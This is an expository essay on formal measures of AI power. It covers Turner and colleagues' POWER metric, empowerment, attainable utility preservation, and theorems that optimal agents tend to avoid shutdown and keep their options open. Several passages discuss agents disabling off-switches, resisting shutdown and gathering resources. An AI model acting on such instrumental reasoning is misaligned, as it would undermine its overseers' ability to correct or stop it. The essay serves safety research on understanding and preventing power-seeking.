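# Power as the value of an agent's options, and whether the definition holds among other agents

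## Decision problems, games and the idea of power as ability

Power here means an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, an idea that decision theorists and AI researchers have tried to make exact. An agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Money, a job or a locked door changes what one person can do. A reputation or an alliance does too, but only through other people, so a good reputation is useless to someone stranded alone on an island. The question is whether one definition of power can cover both cases.

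The line between decision problems and games is a little blurred. A banknote buys something only because a shopkeeper will take it, but shopkeepers do so reliably enough that the holder can treat their willingness as a fact about the surroundings, like the strength of a bridge. By contrast, an ally may change sides on hearing what the other party plans to do.

The best-known attempt at a definition comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure an agent's power by how well it could do on average across many possible goals. They built the measure for one agent in an environment whose rules stay the same.

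### Power as a disposition

Turner and colleagues start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take this view, which philosophers call dispositional, from the work of Sattarov. A disposition is a property that concerns what would happen under certain conditions, so glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, and a millionaire who spends nothing still has the power that money gives. Turner and colleagues use the example of money, which helps with many goals, and contrast it with a person under physical restraint, who can pursue hardly any.

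On this view, an agent's power depends partly on goals the agent does not have. This may look odd because the ordinary word "power" is ambiguous, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. People sometimes use it to mean the ability to get what one happens to want, in which case a prisoner who wants only to sleep would be very powerful. In the other sense, power depends only on how wide a range of outcomes someone can bring about, not on which particular outcomes are in that range. Tarsney adopts the second sense because he wants to predict the behaviour of agents whose final goals nobody knows, and a measure that requires those goals would be useless for that. He also notes that influence is usually a matter of degree, so an agent controls the probabilities of outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves.

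The dispositional view does not specify which goals belong in the range, how much weight each should get, or what to assume about other agents when judging that an agent "could" achieve something. The last question does not arise for the locked door, because a door has no intentions. But any adult citizen could become president if enough voters chose to support them, so in that sense nearly everyone has enormous power, while almost nobody does if the voters' present intentions count as fixed.

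### One agent: the Markov decision process

The standard model of a single agent making a series of choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

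For example, an agent could be in a building with three states: a hall, a workshop, and a room whose door locks behind anyone who enters. From the hall, the agent can stay, walk to the workshop or enter the room. From the workshop, it can stay or return to the hall. In the locked room, every action leaves the agent where it is.

Nothing so far describes what the agent wants. A reward function adds this by assigning a number to each state, and each reward function stands for one possible goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount rate, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count: a reward one step away counts for γ times its face value, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on. If a policy leads through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and onwards, its value is

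R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

or the expected value of that sum where chance plays a part. The optimal value of a state is the largest value that any policy can achieve from there.

Suppose γ is one half, and consider three goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for every step in one place and 0 elsewhere. The optimal values are:

| Goal | Starting in the hall | Starting in the workshop | Starting in the locked room |
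|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the hall | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Be in the workshop | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Be in the locked room | 1 | ½ | 2 |

An agent that is already where it wants to be collects 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to 2. If it is one step away, it collects 1, and if it is two steps away, it collects ½. The locked room has the highest possible value for one goal and no value for the other two, while the hall has some value for all three. The core of Turner and colleagues' measure is averaging down a column, over far more reward functions than these.

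The transition rule can include chance. If the workshop door sticks one time in five, an agent in the hall that wants to be in the workshop should keep trying the door, and its optimal value falls from 1 to 8/9. The discount rate can change the best policy as well as its value. If the reward is 0.4 in the workshop, 1 in the locked room and 0 in the hall, an agent in the workshop should leave for the locked room when γ is above 0.4 and stay when γ is below it. This is because the locked room is two steps away, and an impatient agent will not spend a step in the hall without reward to reach it.

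In this model, adding an action cannot lower the optimal value as long as the old actions work as before, because the agent can ignore the new one.

A modeller can represent a reputation in an MDP. The state would have to include, say, the local lenders' opinion of the agent, since the model has no other memory of past conduct, and the transition rule would specify how that opinion changes after each loan. The lenders are then part of the environment. They respond to the agent's actions by a rule fixed in advance, without predicting what the agent will do next or considering their own interests.

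### Several agents: games

Game theory studies situations in which agents' results depend on one another's choices. According to *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), a lone agent that knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities need only choose the action with the highest expected utility, but the problem becomes considerably more complicated when two or more such agents can affect one another's results.

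The normal form, the simplest description of a game, lists the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Each player tries to maximize their payoff, which plays the role of reward in an MDP. A strategy is a player's way of choosing an action. A player with a pure strategy picks one action, while a player with a mixed strategy picks at random with chosen probabilities. A strategy profile specifies a strategy for every player.

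The table below shows three small examples from Shoham and Leyton-Brown. In the first, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each picks left or right. In the second, Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 takes both coins if they match, while player 2 takes both if they differ. In the third, two people share a network, and each can run correct software, which slows down when traffic is heavy, or defective software, which does not. The payoffs in this game are delays in milliseconds with a minus sign. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

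| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Driving (left / right) | Matching Pennies (heads / tails) | Network (correct / defective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, first | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| First, second | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −4, 0 |
| Second, first | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, −4 |
| Second, second | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |

The driving game is a common-payoff game because both players get the same payoff in every outcome, so their only difficulty is to coordinate. Matching Pennies is a constant-sum game. The payoffs add up to the same number in every outcome (here zero), so whatever one player gains the other loses. Shoham and Leyton-Brown restrict the term to two players. With more than two, the condition need not involve any rivalry, since one can turn any game into a constant-sum game by adding a dummy player who does nothing and whose payoff keeps the total constant.

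A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against particular strategies of the others. If the oncoming driver keeps left, the best response is to keep left. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every outcome the loser would have won by showing the other face. In its only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each gets 0 on average.

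Finding a best response means holding the other players' strategies fixed, which turns the game back into a decision problem for one agent. This is convenient, but it can hide how much a player's payoff depends on the others not responding. A driver who knows which side of the road the other driver will take can always get 1, and so can player 1 in Matching Pennies if they know which face player 2 will show. By that measure, the two positions are equally strong. But when the other player is free to respond, the driver still gets 1 because the other driver has no reason to switch sides, while player 1 loses it because player 2 will show the other face.

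In the network game, unlike in the single-agent case, giving both users an extra option makes both worse off. The defective software gives a user a shorter delay whatever the other user does, so two rational users who play once both choose it and both wait 3 milliseconds. If neither could install it, both would wait 1 millisecond.

Players often do not know what the others want. Game theorists handle this with Bayesian games, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 and 1968. Each player has a type, which is private information that can include the player's goal. The types come from a probability distribution that all the players know, and a strategy specifies what a player does for each type they might have. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that such games, like games that unfold over time, can be rewritten as much larger games in normal form.

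Suppose the oncoming driver is an ordinary motorist with probability 0.8 and otherwise a prankster, who gets a payoff of 1 when the two cars meet on the same strip of road and 0 when they pass safely. In one equilibrium, the first driver and an ordinary motorist both keep left, while a prankster goes right. Under these strategies, the first driver can expect a payoff of at most 0.8, down from 1. The road and the car are the same, and only the distribution of the other driver's possible goals has changed.

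### The instrumental convergence thesis

The reason for measuring an artificial agent's power comes from an argument about goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. He holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. We could not then guess a machine's final goals from its intelligence, but we might still be able to guess some of its instrumental goals.

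This second claim is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better reasoning and information, better technology, and resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi has a reason to stay switched on, because it would compute fewer digits if it were turned off, and a reason to acquire more computers. The philosopher Gallow describes Bostrom as much less confident about a superintelligent agent's ends than about its means.

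The thesis's inference from "useful for most goals" to "likely to be pursued" is open to doubt, because a useful thing may have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Bostrom acknowledges this. An agent with a reliable adviser, for example, may have little need of more intelligence, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock. The presence of other agents creates further exceptions. Agents generally have reason to preserve their final goals, but an agent might have reason to change them if potential partners can inspect them and will deal only with someone who values keeping promises.

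The word "power" plays little part in Bostrom's paper. Later writers grouped the instrumental goals he proposed under it, and Tarsney explains that this is natural because staying alive, learning and gathering resources all look like ways of being able to do more. Turner and colleagues meant their theorems to make precise the resulting claim that intelligent agents would seek power. Researchers had long disputed this claim. Some expected intelligent agents to seek power over their surroundings, and others thought that to expect this was to read human drives into machines.

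Without a definition of power, the two camps cannot test their disagreement. An AI agent that runs a small business might build up a large reserve of cash. One observer might see this as a bid for influence and another as prudent saving, and either description fits almost anything the agent might do next. If a definition assigns a quantity to each situation the agent could enter, an observer can check whether the agent tends to choose situations where that quantity is high, and whether it still does so when its task gives it no reason to.

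A definition of power can also make it trivially true that every agent has a reason to want power. Tarsney quotes Gallow's warning that this happens if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up. A useful definition has to allow that an agent might do better by turning power down. In 2025, Tarsney judged that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory general formalisation. He thought the theorems in the reinforcement learning literature assume too much about the form of the agent's goals and the situations it faces.

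One of those assumptions is that the agent acts alone. Bostrom's strongest argument that an agent has reason to acquire unlimited resources concerns an agent without serious rivals. When an agent cannot rule out other powerful agents, he writes, strategic considerations complicate its reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Nine years later, Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that give enough weight to the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others around them. They said they did not yet have a formal understanding of whether, when or why this happens.

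## POWER and attainable utility for a single agent

In the earlier example, a building has a hall, a workshop and a room that locks behind anyone who enters. If γ is one half and the agent is equally likely to want to be in each of the three places, averaging down the columns gives 4/3 for the hall, 7/6 for the workshop and 2/3 for the locked room. Turner and colleagues call each of these averages the average optimal value. It depends on a distribution D over reward functions, which gives each possible goal a probability. They require rewards under D to be bounded so that the average exists.

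### From average value to POWER

Average optimal value ranks the three places sensibly, but it has two defects as a measure of power. The first is that it includes the reward of the agent's present state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. A corridor that the agent must leave at once would score well if many goals rewarded standing in it, although the agent has no control over being there. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the present state's reward.

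The other defect is one of scale. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when γ is one half and 100 when γ is 0.99, and which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Without the present reward, the weights on the remaining steps are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, and these add up to γ/(1−γ). Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. The result is the definition of POWER:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

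Here s is the current state, V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value for the reward function R, and E_{R∼D} is the average over reward functions drawn from D. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards the agent can collect from the next step onwards, with nearer steps counting for more. It is on the same scale as the rewards.

| | Hall | Workshop | Locked room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimal value, γ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
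| POWER, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 33.3 |
| POWER, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.33 |

The hall has a POWER of 1 because the agent can be in any place it wants at the next step and stay there. From the workshop, it needs an extra step to reach the locked room, but this delay matters little to a patient agent.

### Rewards drawn at random

Turner and colleagues use a much larger set of goals in their own example. They draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and compare three states.

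In a terminal state, the agent can only stay and collect the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2.

In another state, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It settles in whichever has the higher reward, so the state's POWER is the average of the larger of two draws. Both draws fall below a number x with probability x², so the larger one exceeds x with probability 1 − x². Integrating this over x from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/3, or 2/3.

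The remaining state also has a neighbour, but the agent cannot rest there and must come straight back. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the best the agent can do is alternate. On the first, third and fifth steps and so on, it gets the larger of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On the even steps it is back at its starting state whatever its goal, and gets 1/2 on average. The odd steps carry a total weight of 1/(1+γ) and the even ones γ/(1+γ), so

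POWER = (1/(1+γ)) × (2/3 + γ/2)

This is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. As γ approaches 0, it rises to 2/3, because an agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by having to return.

By the same reasoning, POWER is n/(n+1) at a state from which the agent can settle in any of n places. Going from one place to two raises POWER by 0.17, while going from ten to a hundred raises it by only 0.08. The second gain is smaller because the agent ends up in only one place, and with ten to choose from it can already expect a reward of 0.91. Once an agent has many options, POWER is therefore a poor measure of how many it has.

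### Limits, comparisons and what the agent knows

POWER cannot exceed the average, over goals, of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. Turner and colleagues prove that a state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and then stay there. The hall meets both conditions.

They also prove that POWER changes little across moves the agent can easily undo. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). For the hall and the workshop, this bound is 0.01 when γ is 0.99, and the actual difference is about 0.003. If a patient agent's POWER falls by a large amount, it has therefore done something it cannot quickly reverse, such as entering the locked room.

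Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing two actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. In the hall, staying put seeks more POWER than entering the locked room. A gamble that left the agent in the hall or the locked room with equal probability would have an expected POWER of 2/3, which is less than the workshop's. The definition does not refer to motives, so an agent that walks into the hall to look at a painting seeks POWER just as much as one that goes there to keep its options open. The comparison also depends on D. If D contained only goals that reward the locked room, that room would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues' theorems concern which states have more POWER under most distributions.

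The formula also assumes that the agent knows how to get the most out of its situation. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, in which some policy chooses the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a player has the power to win. For such cases, they define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows.

They illustrate it with an agent that has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. Half of them lead left, where the agent can easily reach either of two final states. The other half lead right, where two actions each lead to a different final state and all the rest lead to a third. An agent that learns by trying things at random will practically never find those two actions. With uniform rewards and γ at 1, the right-hand side has a POWER of 3/4 and the left-hand side 2/3, but given what the agent knows, the right-hand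 side is worth only 1/2. So going right seeks POWER under the original definition, while going left does under the revised one. The revised version seems closer to what people mean by power, but using it requires knowing what the agent would do for every goal it might have.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of an agent's control that doesn't depend on goals. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the state it observes n steps later. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Engineers call its maximum the capacity of a channel, and here the channel runs from the agent's actions to the state it later observes. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps. The hall has an empowerment of log₂ 3,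 or about 1.6 bits, at every n. The workshop has 1 bit when n is 1 and log₂ 3 bits for larger n, and the locked room has 0.

Turner and colleagues describe a pair of environments in which empowerment is equal for every n, although one clearly gives the agent more control. To see how this can happen, suppose an agent starts at the entrance of a small building, walks through one of two corridors, A or B, and then stays for good in one of two rooms, X or Y. In the first version, corridor A leads only to X and corridor B only to Y. In the second, each corridor leads to both rooms. In both versions, there are two places the agent can be after any given number of steps, one or more, so its empowerment is always 1 bit.

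However, the agent can pass through A and end up in Y only in the second version, so the entrance has more POWER there. With uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, its POWER is 2/3 in the second version, because the agent can choose the better corridor and then the better room. In the first version, each corridor leads to a fixed room, so the agent can only choose the better corridor-room pair, and the entrance's POWER is 37/60, or about 0.62.

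This counts against the usual form of empowerment more than against the idea behind it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that one could measure the capacity between the agent's actions and its whole path instead of a single later state. The first version of the building has two possible paths and the second has four, so this measure would give 1 bit and 2 bits.

The choice of n is harder to resolve. Turner and colleagues show a state whose empowerment alternates as n switches between odd and even, so it never converges as n grows, whereas POWER converges as γ approaches 1. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) objects that empowerment can jump when this arbitrary horizon changes. But γ is also a choice if nobody knows how patient the agent is, and POWER, unlike empowerment, needs a distribution over goals. That makes empowerment attractive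 where nobody can say what the goals might be, and researchers have tried to estimate it for language-model agents.

### Attainable utility preservation

Two years before they published POWER, some of the same researchers used optimal values to limit the damage an agent can do when its reward function is slightly wrong. A designer can correct a robot's reward function later, but that is too late if the robot has already broken the equipment. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed that the agent should avoid changing how well it could achieve other goals. They call the optimal value for each of these goals the agent's attainable utility for that goal, and they call the method attainable utility preservation (AUP).

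The designer supplies a main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the value, under R_i, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally for R_i afterwards, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

The upper sum is the penalty, which is the total change in attainable utility compared with doing nothing. The lower sum puts the penalty on a standard scale, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

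Suppose the auxiliary set for the building contains three goals, one for being in each place. For an agent in the hall, when γ is 0.99, entering the locked room gives a scaled penalty of 0.67, while walking to the workshop gives only 0.01. When γ is 0.5, the penalty for walking to the workshop rises to 0.42, because an agent that discounts future reward heavily loses much more by being one step further from where it might want to be.

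The penalty counts gains as well as losses, although nobody minds a robot becoming better at its proper task. Turner and colleagues include gains because the agent might otherwise prevent its own shutdown. Suppose the agent will be switched off if it does nothing. Disabling the switch increases what it can attain for nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Designers want the agent to remain able to pursue the right goal, but they also need to be able to give it that goal.

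AUP differs from a rule against changing POWER because it counts gains and losses separately for each goal. For example, a lift might take the agent to one sealed room by default and to another if it presses a button. With independent uniform rewards, both rooms have a POWER of 1/2, so pressing the button doesn't change POWER. But it changes what the agent can attain for almost every goal, so AUP would penalise it.

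Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid environments. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. In three of the environments, it had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner (Options), bumping into a person (Damage) or disabling an off-switch (Correction). In Offset, it earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt and was not supposed to put the vase back afterward. In Interference, it was not supposed to block a pallet already on its way to a person. Completing the task scored 1 point, and causing the side effect subtracted 2, a penalty the agent never saw. The agent learned the values of 30 random auxiliary reward functions over 6,000 episodes, with γ at 0.996 and λ at 0.67.

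| Agent | Environments failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner, no penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| Relative reachability (an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach) | Correction, Offset |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Offset |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Correction |
| AUP without a model of the environment | Correction |
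| Full AUP | None |

The failures show why the comparison with doing nothing has to restart at each step. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent blocked the pallet to keep things as they were.

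The off-switch result is weaker than the table suggests. The full AUP agent had a perfect model of its environment and compared outcomes nine steps ahead. An agent without the model compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. If the auxiliary goal is to stay on and γ is 0.996, those options are worth 250 and 249, so the penalty before scaling is 1, even though the true difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. This agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it would never reach the goal in an ordinary task either.

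As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. This correlation is not very surprising in worlds with a few dozen states, where a crate stuck in a corner obstructs a large share of what an agent could want to do.

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from random exploration. They measured side effects as damage to green cells, which the main reward ignored. On the task with randomly appearing cells, AUP earned 111% of the reward of a standard learning algorithm with 39% of its side effects. On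 another task it removed only a quarter of the side effects, and on a third it cut them to 63% but earned less reward. A crude method that penalized any change from the initial state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random cells, but it usually earned no reward when cells appeared at random. The researchers tested the agents in their training environments. Increasing the penalty eventually made the agent stop moving.

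Later work uses AUP as one component among others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts it to an agent that cannot observe the whole state. The penalty is the average change in the expected value of auxiliary utilities, given the agent's beliefs before and after an action. It ranks fourth of five objectives, below deferring to a human, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth, and above the task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses AUP's step-by-step comparison with doing nothing in its own side-effect penalty.

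*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects only the agent's own options. People benefit when what they want to do depends on the same things as those options, such as a factory floor free of spilt paint. But if a robot locks a worker out of a room and keeps the key, the robot's own attainable utilities may barely change.

### The same futures for every goal

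POWER can also be written in a way that makes one of its assumptions easier to see. For each policy, Turner and colleagues record how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The set of all these records from state s, written F(s), describes every future the agent could bring about. Then

POWER_D(s, γ) = E_{R∼D}[max_{f∈F(s)} ((1−γ)/γ) × (f − e_s)·R]

where f is one of the records, e_s removes the present visit to s, and the dot means multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up. The maximum is inside the average. For every reward function drawn from D, the agent picks the best record, but it always picks from the same set. F(s) depends on the state and the transition rule, and both are settled before anyone draws a goal.

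This is obviously right for locked doors, and it also holds for lenders who follow a fixed rule about past conduct. Such a lender will make the same offer to an applicant who means to repay and one who means to disappear with the money, if the two have behaved alike so far. A lender who can guess their intentions will refuse the one who means to disappear, so the futures open to an applicant then depend on what the applicant wants.

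## The power-seeking theorems and the symmetry they require

POWER depends on which goals are averaged, so a claim that agents "tend" to seek power needs a definition of "tend" that does not depend on one chosen distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues derive one from symmetry. In some environments, the futures open to an agent in one place match, after relabelling, part of the futures open to it in another. They prove that the larger set is then better for at least as many goals as the smaller one is.

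### Visit distributions and copies

Turner and colleagues call each record of discounted visits in F(s) a visit distribution. In the building with a hall, a workshop and a locked room, an agent in the hall has four visit distributions. With γ at one half, they are:

| Policy, starting in the hall | Hall | Workshop | Locked room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the workshop and stay there | 1 | 1 | 0 |
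| Enter the locked room | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Walk back and forth | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Walking back and forth is never the single best policy. Its row is a weighted average of the rows above for staying and for settling in the workshop, so it cannot have a higher value than both. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is strictly better than the others for some reward function at some discount rate. The results often need only the non-dominated distributions, because an agent can always achieve the highest value with one of them.

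From the locked room, the only visit distribution is 2 visits to the locked room. Swapping the names of the hall and the locked room turns this into 2 visits to the hall, which is the first row of the table. The hall's set of futures therefore contains a copy of the locked room's. In general, one set contains a copy of another if some relabelling turns every member of the smaller set into a member of the larger one. The relabelling may only swap states in pairs and leave the others alone, and the match has to hold at every discount rate.

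### Counting the members of an orbit

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can get by permuting its rewards among the states. The orbit of a goal that rewards only the locked room has three members, one for each place that could hold the reward. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit. If the distribution draws each state's reward independently by the same rule, permuting the states leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has one member.

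In definition 6.5, an inequality holds "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy its reverse. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which ties abstain. With the three goals of being in one place, the hall beats the locked room by two votes to none. The hall has more POWER for two of the goals. The two places tie for the goal of being in the locked room, because POWER leaves out the present step and the agent can be in that room from the next step onwards whether it starts there or in the hall.

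Because the definition uses "at least as numerous", "for most" can mean an even split. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the definition with a strict inequality, although his explanation in words has "at least as many". The strict version cannot be right. A goal that rewards every state equally has an orbit of one member, which favors neither side, so the count is zero on each side and the strict inequality fails. The definition also counts every member of the orbit equally, although, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers may be more likely to specify some members than others, and it leaves open whether such a count predicts anything about real agents.

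### What the theorems assume and conclude

Turner and colleagues illustrate the results with an agent at a fork that has three exits. One leads to shutdown, a single state the agent can never leave. The others lead to a left wing and a right wing, each with an entrance and two rooms. The agent can stay in either room of the right wing but only in the lower room of the left wing, where it must go to the lower room immediately after visiting the upper one. It cannot return to the fork or stay in either entrance. The left exit allows four visit distributions and the right exit allows six, four of which are copies of the left-hand ones.

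Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated part of F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate. If s also has non-dominated futures outside the copy, then the converse fails for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. In at least one orbit, more distributions then give s greater POWER than s′ than the reverse. The lower right room therefore has at least as much POWER as the lower left room for most distributions, and both have at least as much as shutdown. Turner and colleagues caution that these comparisons are only pairwise. The goals under which the left room ranks above shutdown may differ from those under which the right room ranks above the left, so it does not follow that all three rank in that order under most goals.

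Proposition 6.9 compares actions instead of states. Suppose the futures that begin with action a contain a copy of those that begin with action a′. If the agent cannot return to its present state after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most distributions. If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking those actions or equivalent ones, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for most distributions. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate, and both conditions hold at the fork when a is going right and a′ is going left.

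An even split can happen in this example. The environment has eight states, so a goal that rewards a single state has eight members in its orbit. Three put the reward in the left wing, which makes going left optimal, and three put it in the right wing, which makes going right optimal. The other two put it at the fork or in shutdown, where it favors neither wing. Going right gains an advantage only for goals with more structure, such as wanting to settle in one upper room but being willing to accept the other.

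Proposition 6.9 does not rank the wings above shutdown, because an agent that shuts down is in its final state at the next step, while one that enters a wing must first pass through the entrance. Thorstad nevertheless derives the order right, left, shutdown for every discount rate. This order can fail. Suppose one state has a reward of −1 and the rest have 0. If the bad state is the left entrance or the lower left room, the agent cannot go left without visiting it, so shutting down is better. Going left is better only if the bad state is shutdown itself. Shutting down is therefore better in two cases and worse in one, and the two options are equally good in the other five.

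The paper's main result on shutdown is about agents that do not discount the future (γ = 1). Such an agent maximises its average reward per step over the long run, so it matters only where the agent ends up, whether in one state or in a repeating cycle. Turner and colleagues call the long-run share of time spent in each state a recurrent state distribution, or RSD. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, D and D′, that the agent can bring about from the same state. If D contains a copy of D′, and none of the remaining non-dominated RSDs visits a state that either set visits, then for most distributions the agent is at least as likely to find it optimal to end up in D as in D′. The extra step through an entrance is no longer an obstacle, because it does not affect the long-run average.

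Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state. If the agent can reach and settle in another state, then for most distributions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the given state. If there are two other such states, the converse fails. In the building, a goal with rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 has six permutations. The locked room gets the highest reward in two of them, so a fully patient agent should stay out in the other four. With a thousand rooms to settle in, all with different rewards, a given room would be best in only one permutation in a thousand, although the corollary guarantees its result for only half of the permutations.

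In their Pac-Man example, Turner and colleagues treat the "game over" screen as a state the player can never leave. They consider a position where going left means running into a ghost, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible RSDs. The corollary then implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score. The corollary does not imply that agents avoid passing through a state. A robot might cross the middle of a room many times without settling there. Shutdown is different because an agent that enters it stays in it.

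Since POWER changes continuously with γ, an action that leads to strictly more POWER when γ is 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left for future work the question of how the chance that an action is optimal at γ = 1 relates to the chance that it is optimal when γ is slightly below 1.

### One swap of rewards

The proofs work by matching each goal that favours the smaller set of futures with a goal that favours the larger one. Suppose a goal R makes going left at the fork better than going right. Swapping the rewards of the two entrances, of the two lower rooms and of the two upper rooms gives a new goal, R′. Let left(R) and right(R) be the best values the agent can get through each exit under R.

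The right wing has a copy of every future in the left wing. So whatever the agent could collect on the left under R, it can collect on the right under R′, and right(R′) is at least left(R). By the same reasoning, whatever it can collect on the left under R′, it could have collected on the right under R, so right(R) is at least left(R′). Together these give

right(R′) ≥ left(R) > right(R) ≥ left(R′)

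and going right is better under R′. Swapping the rewards again brings back R, so no two goals that favour the left can have the same partner. Goals that favour the right must therefore be at least as numerous in the orbit.

The matching does not work in reverse. Suppose the upper right room has a reward of 1, the upper left room 0.9 and everything else 0, with γ at 0.9. Going right is better. After the swap, the upper left room has the 1 and the upper right room the 0.9, but going right is still better because the agent can stay in the upper right room and can be in the upper left one only every other step. The same argument applies to POWER, with distributions in place of single goals and average values in place of values.

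The swap also explains the condition about other actions. It doesn't change the value of shutdown, so shutdown cannot invalidate the comparison. If the third exit also led into the left wing, the swap would change that exit's value too. The exits must also lead to the same places whatever the agent wants, which would no longer be true if someone who learned the agent's goal could lock one of them.

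The argument also applies to agents that are not perfectly rational, as long as changing an agent's goal redirects its choices in the right way. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument beyond optimal policies and fully observable environments. They considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from their environment.

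### More POWER, or better for more goals

The results support two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that an action leads to more POWER, and the other is that the action is optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in appendix B where only one of these is true, even though POWER is an average of optimal values.

In one layout that produces their figures, an agent chooses between a lounge and a corridor. It can settle in the lounge or go on from there to the corridor. From the corridor, it must enter one of two rooms and stay there. Suppose each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ approaches 1. The lounge gives the agent three places to settle and has a POWER of 3/4, while the corridor gives it two and has a POWER of 2/3. Yet going to the lounge is optimal with probability 1/3, and going to the corridor with probability 2/3. If either room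 is the best place to settle, the agent should go straight to the corridor, because going through the lounge would delay it by a step.

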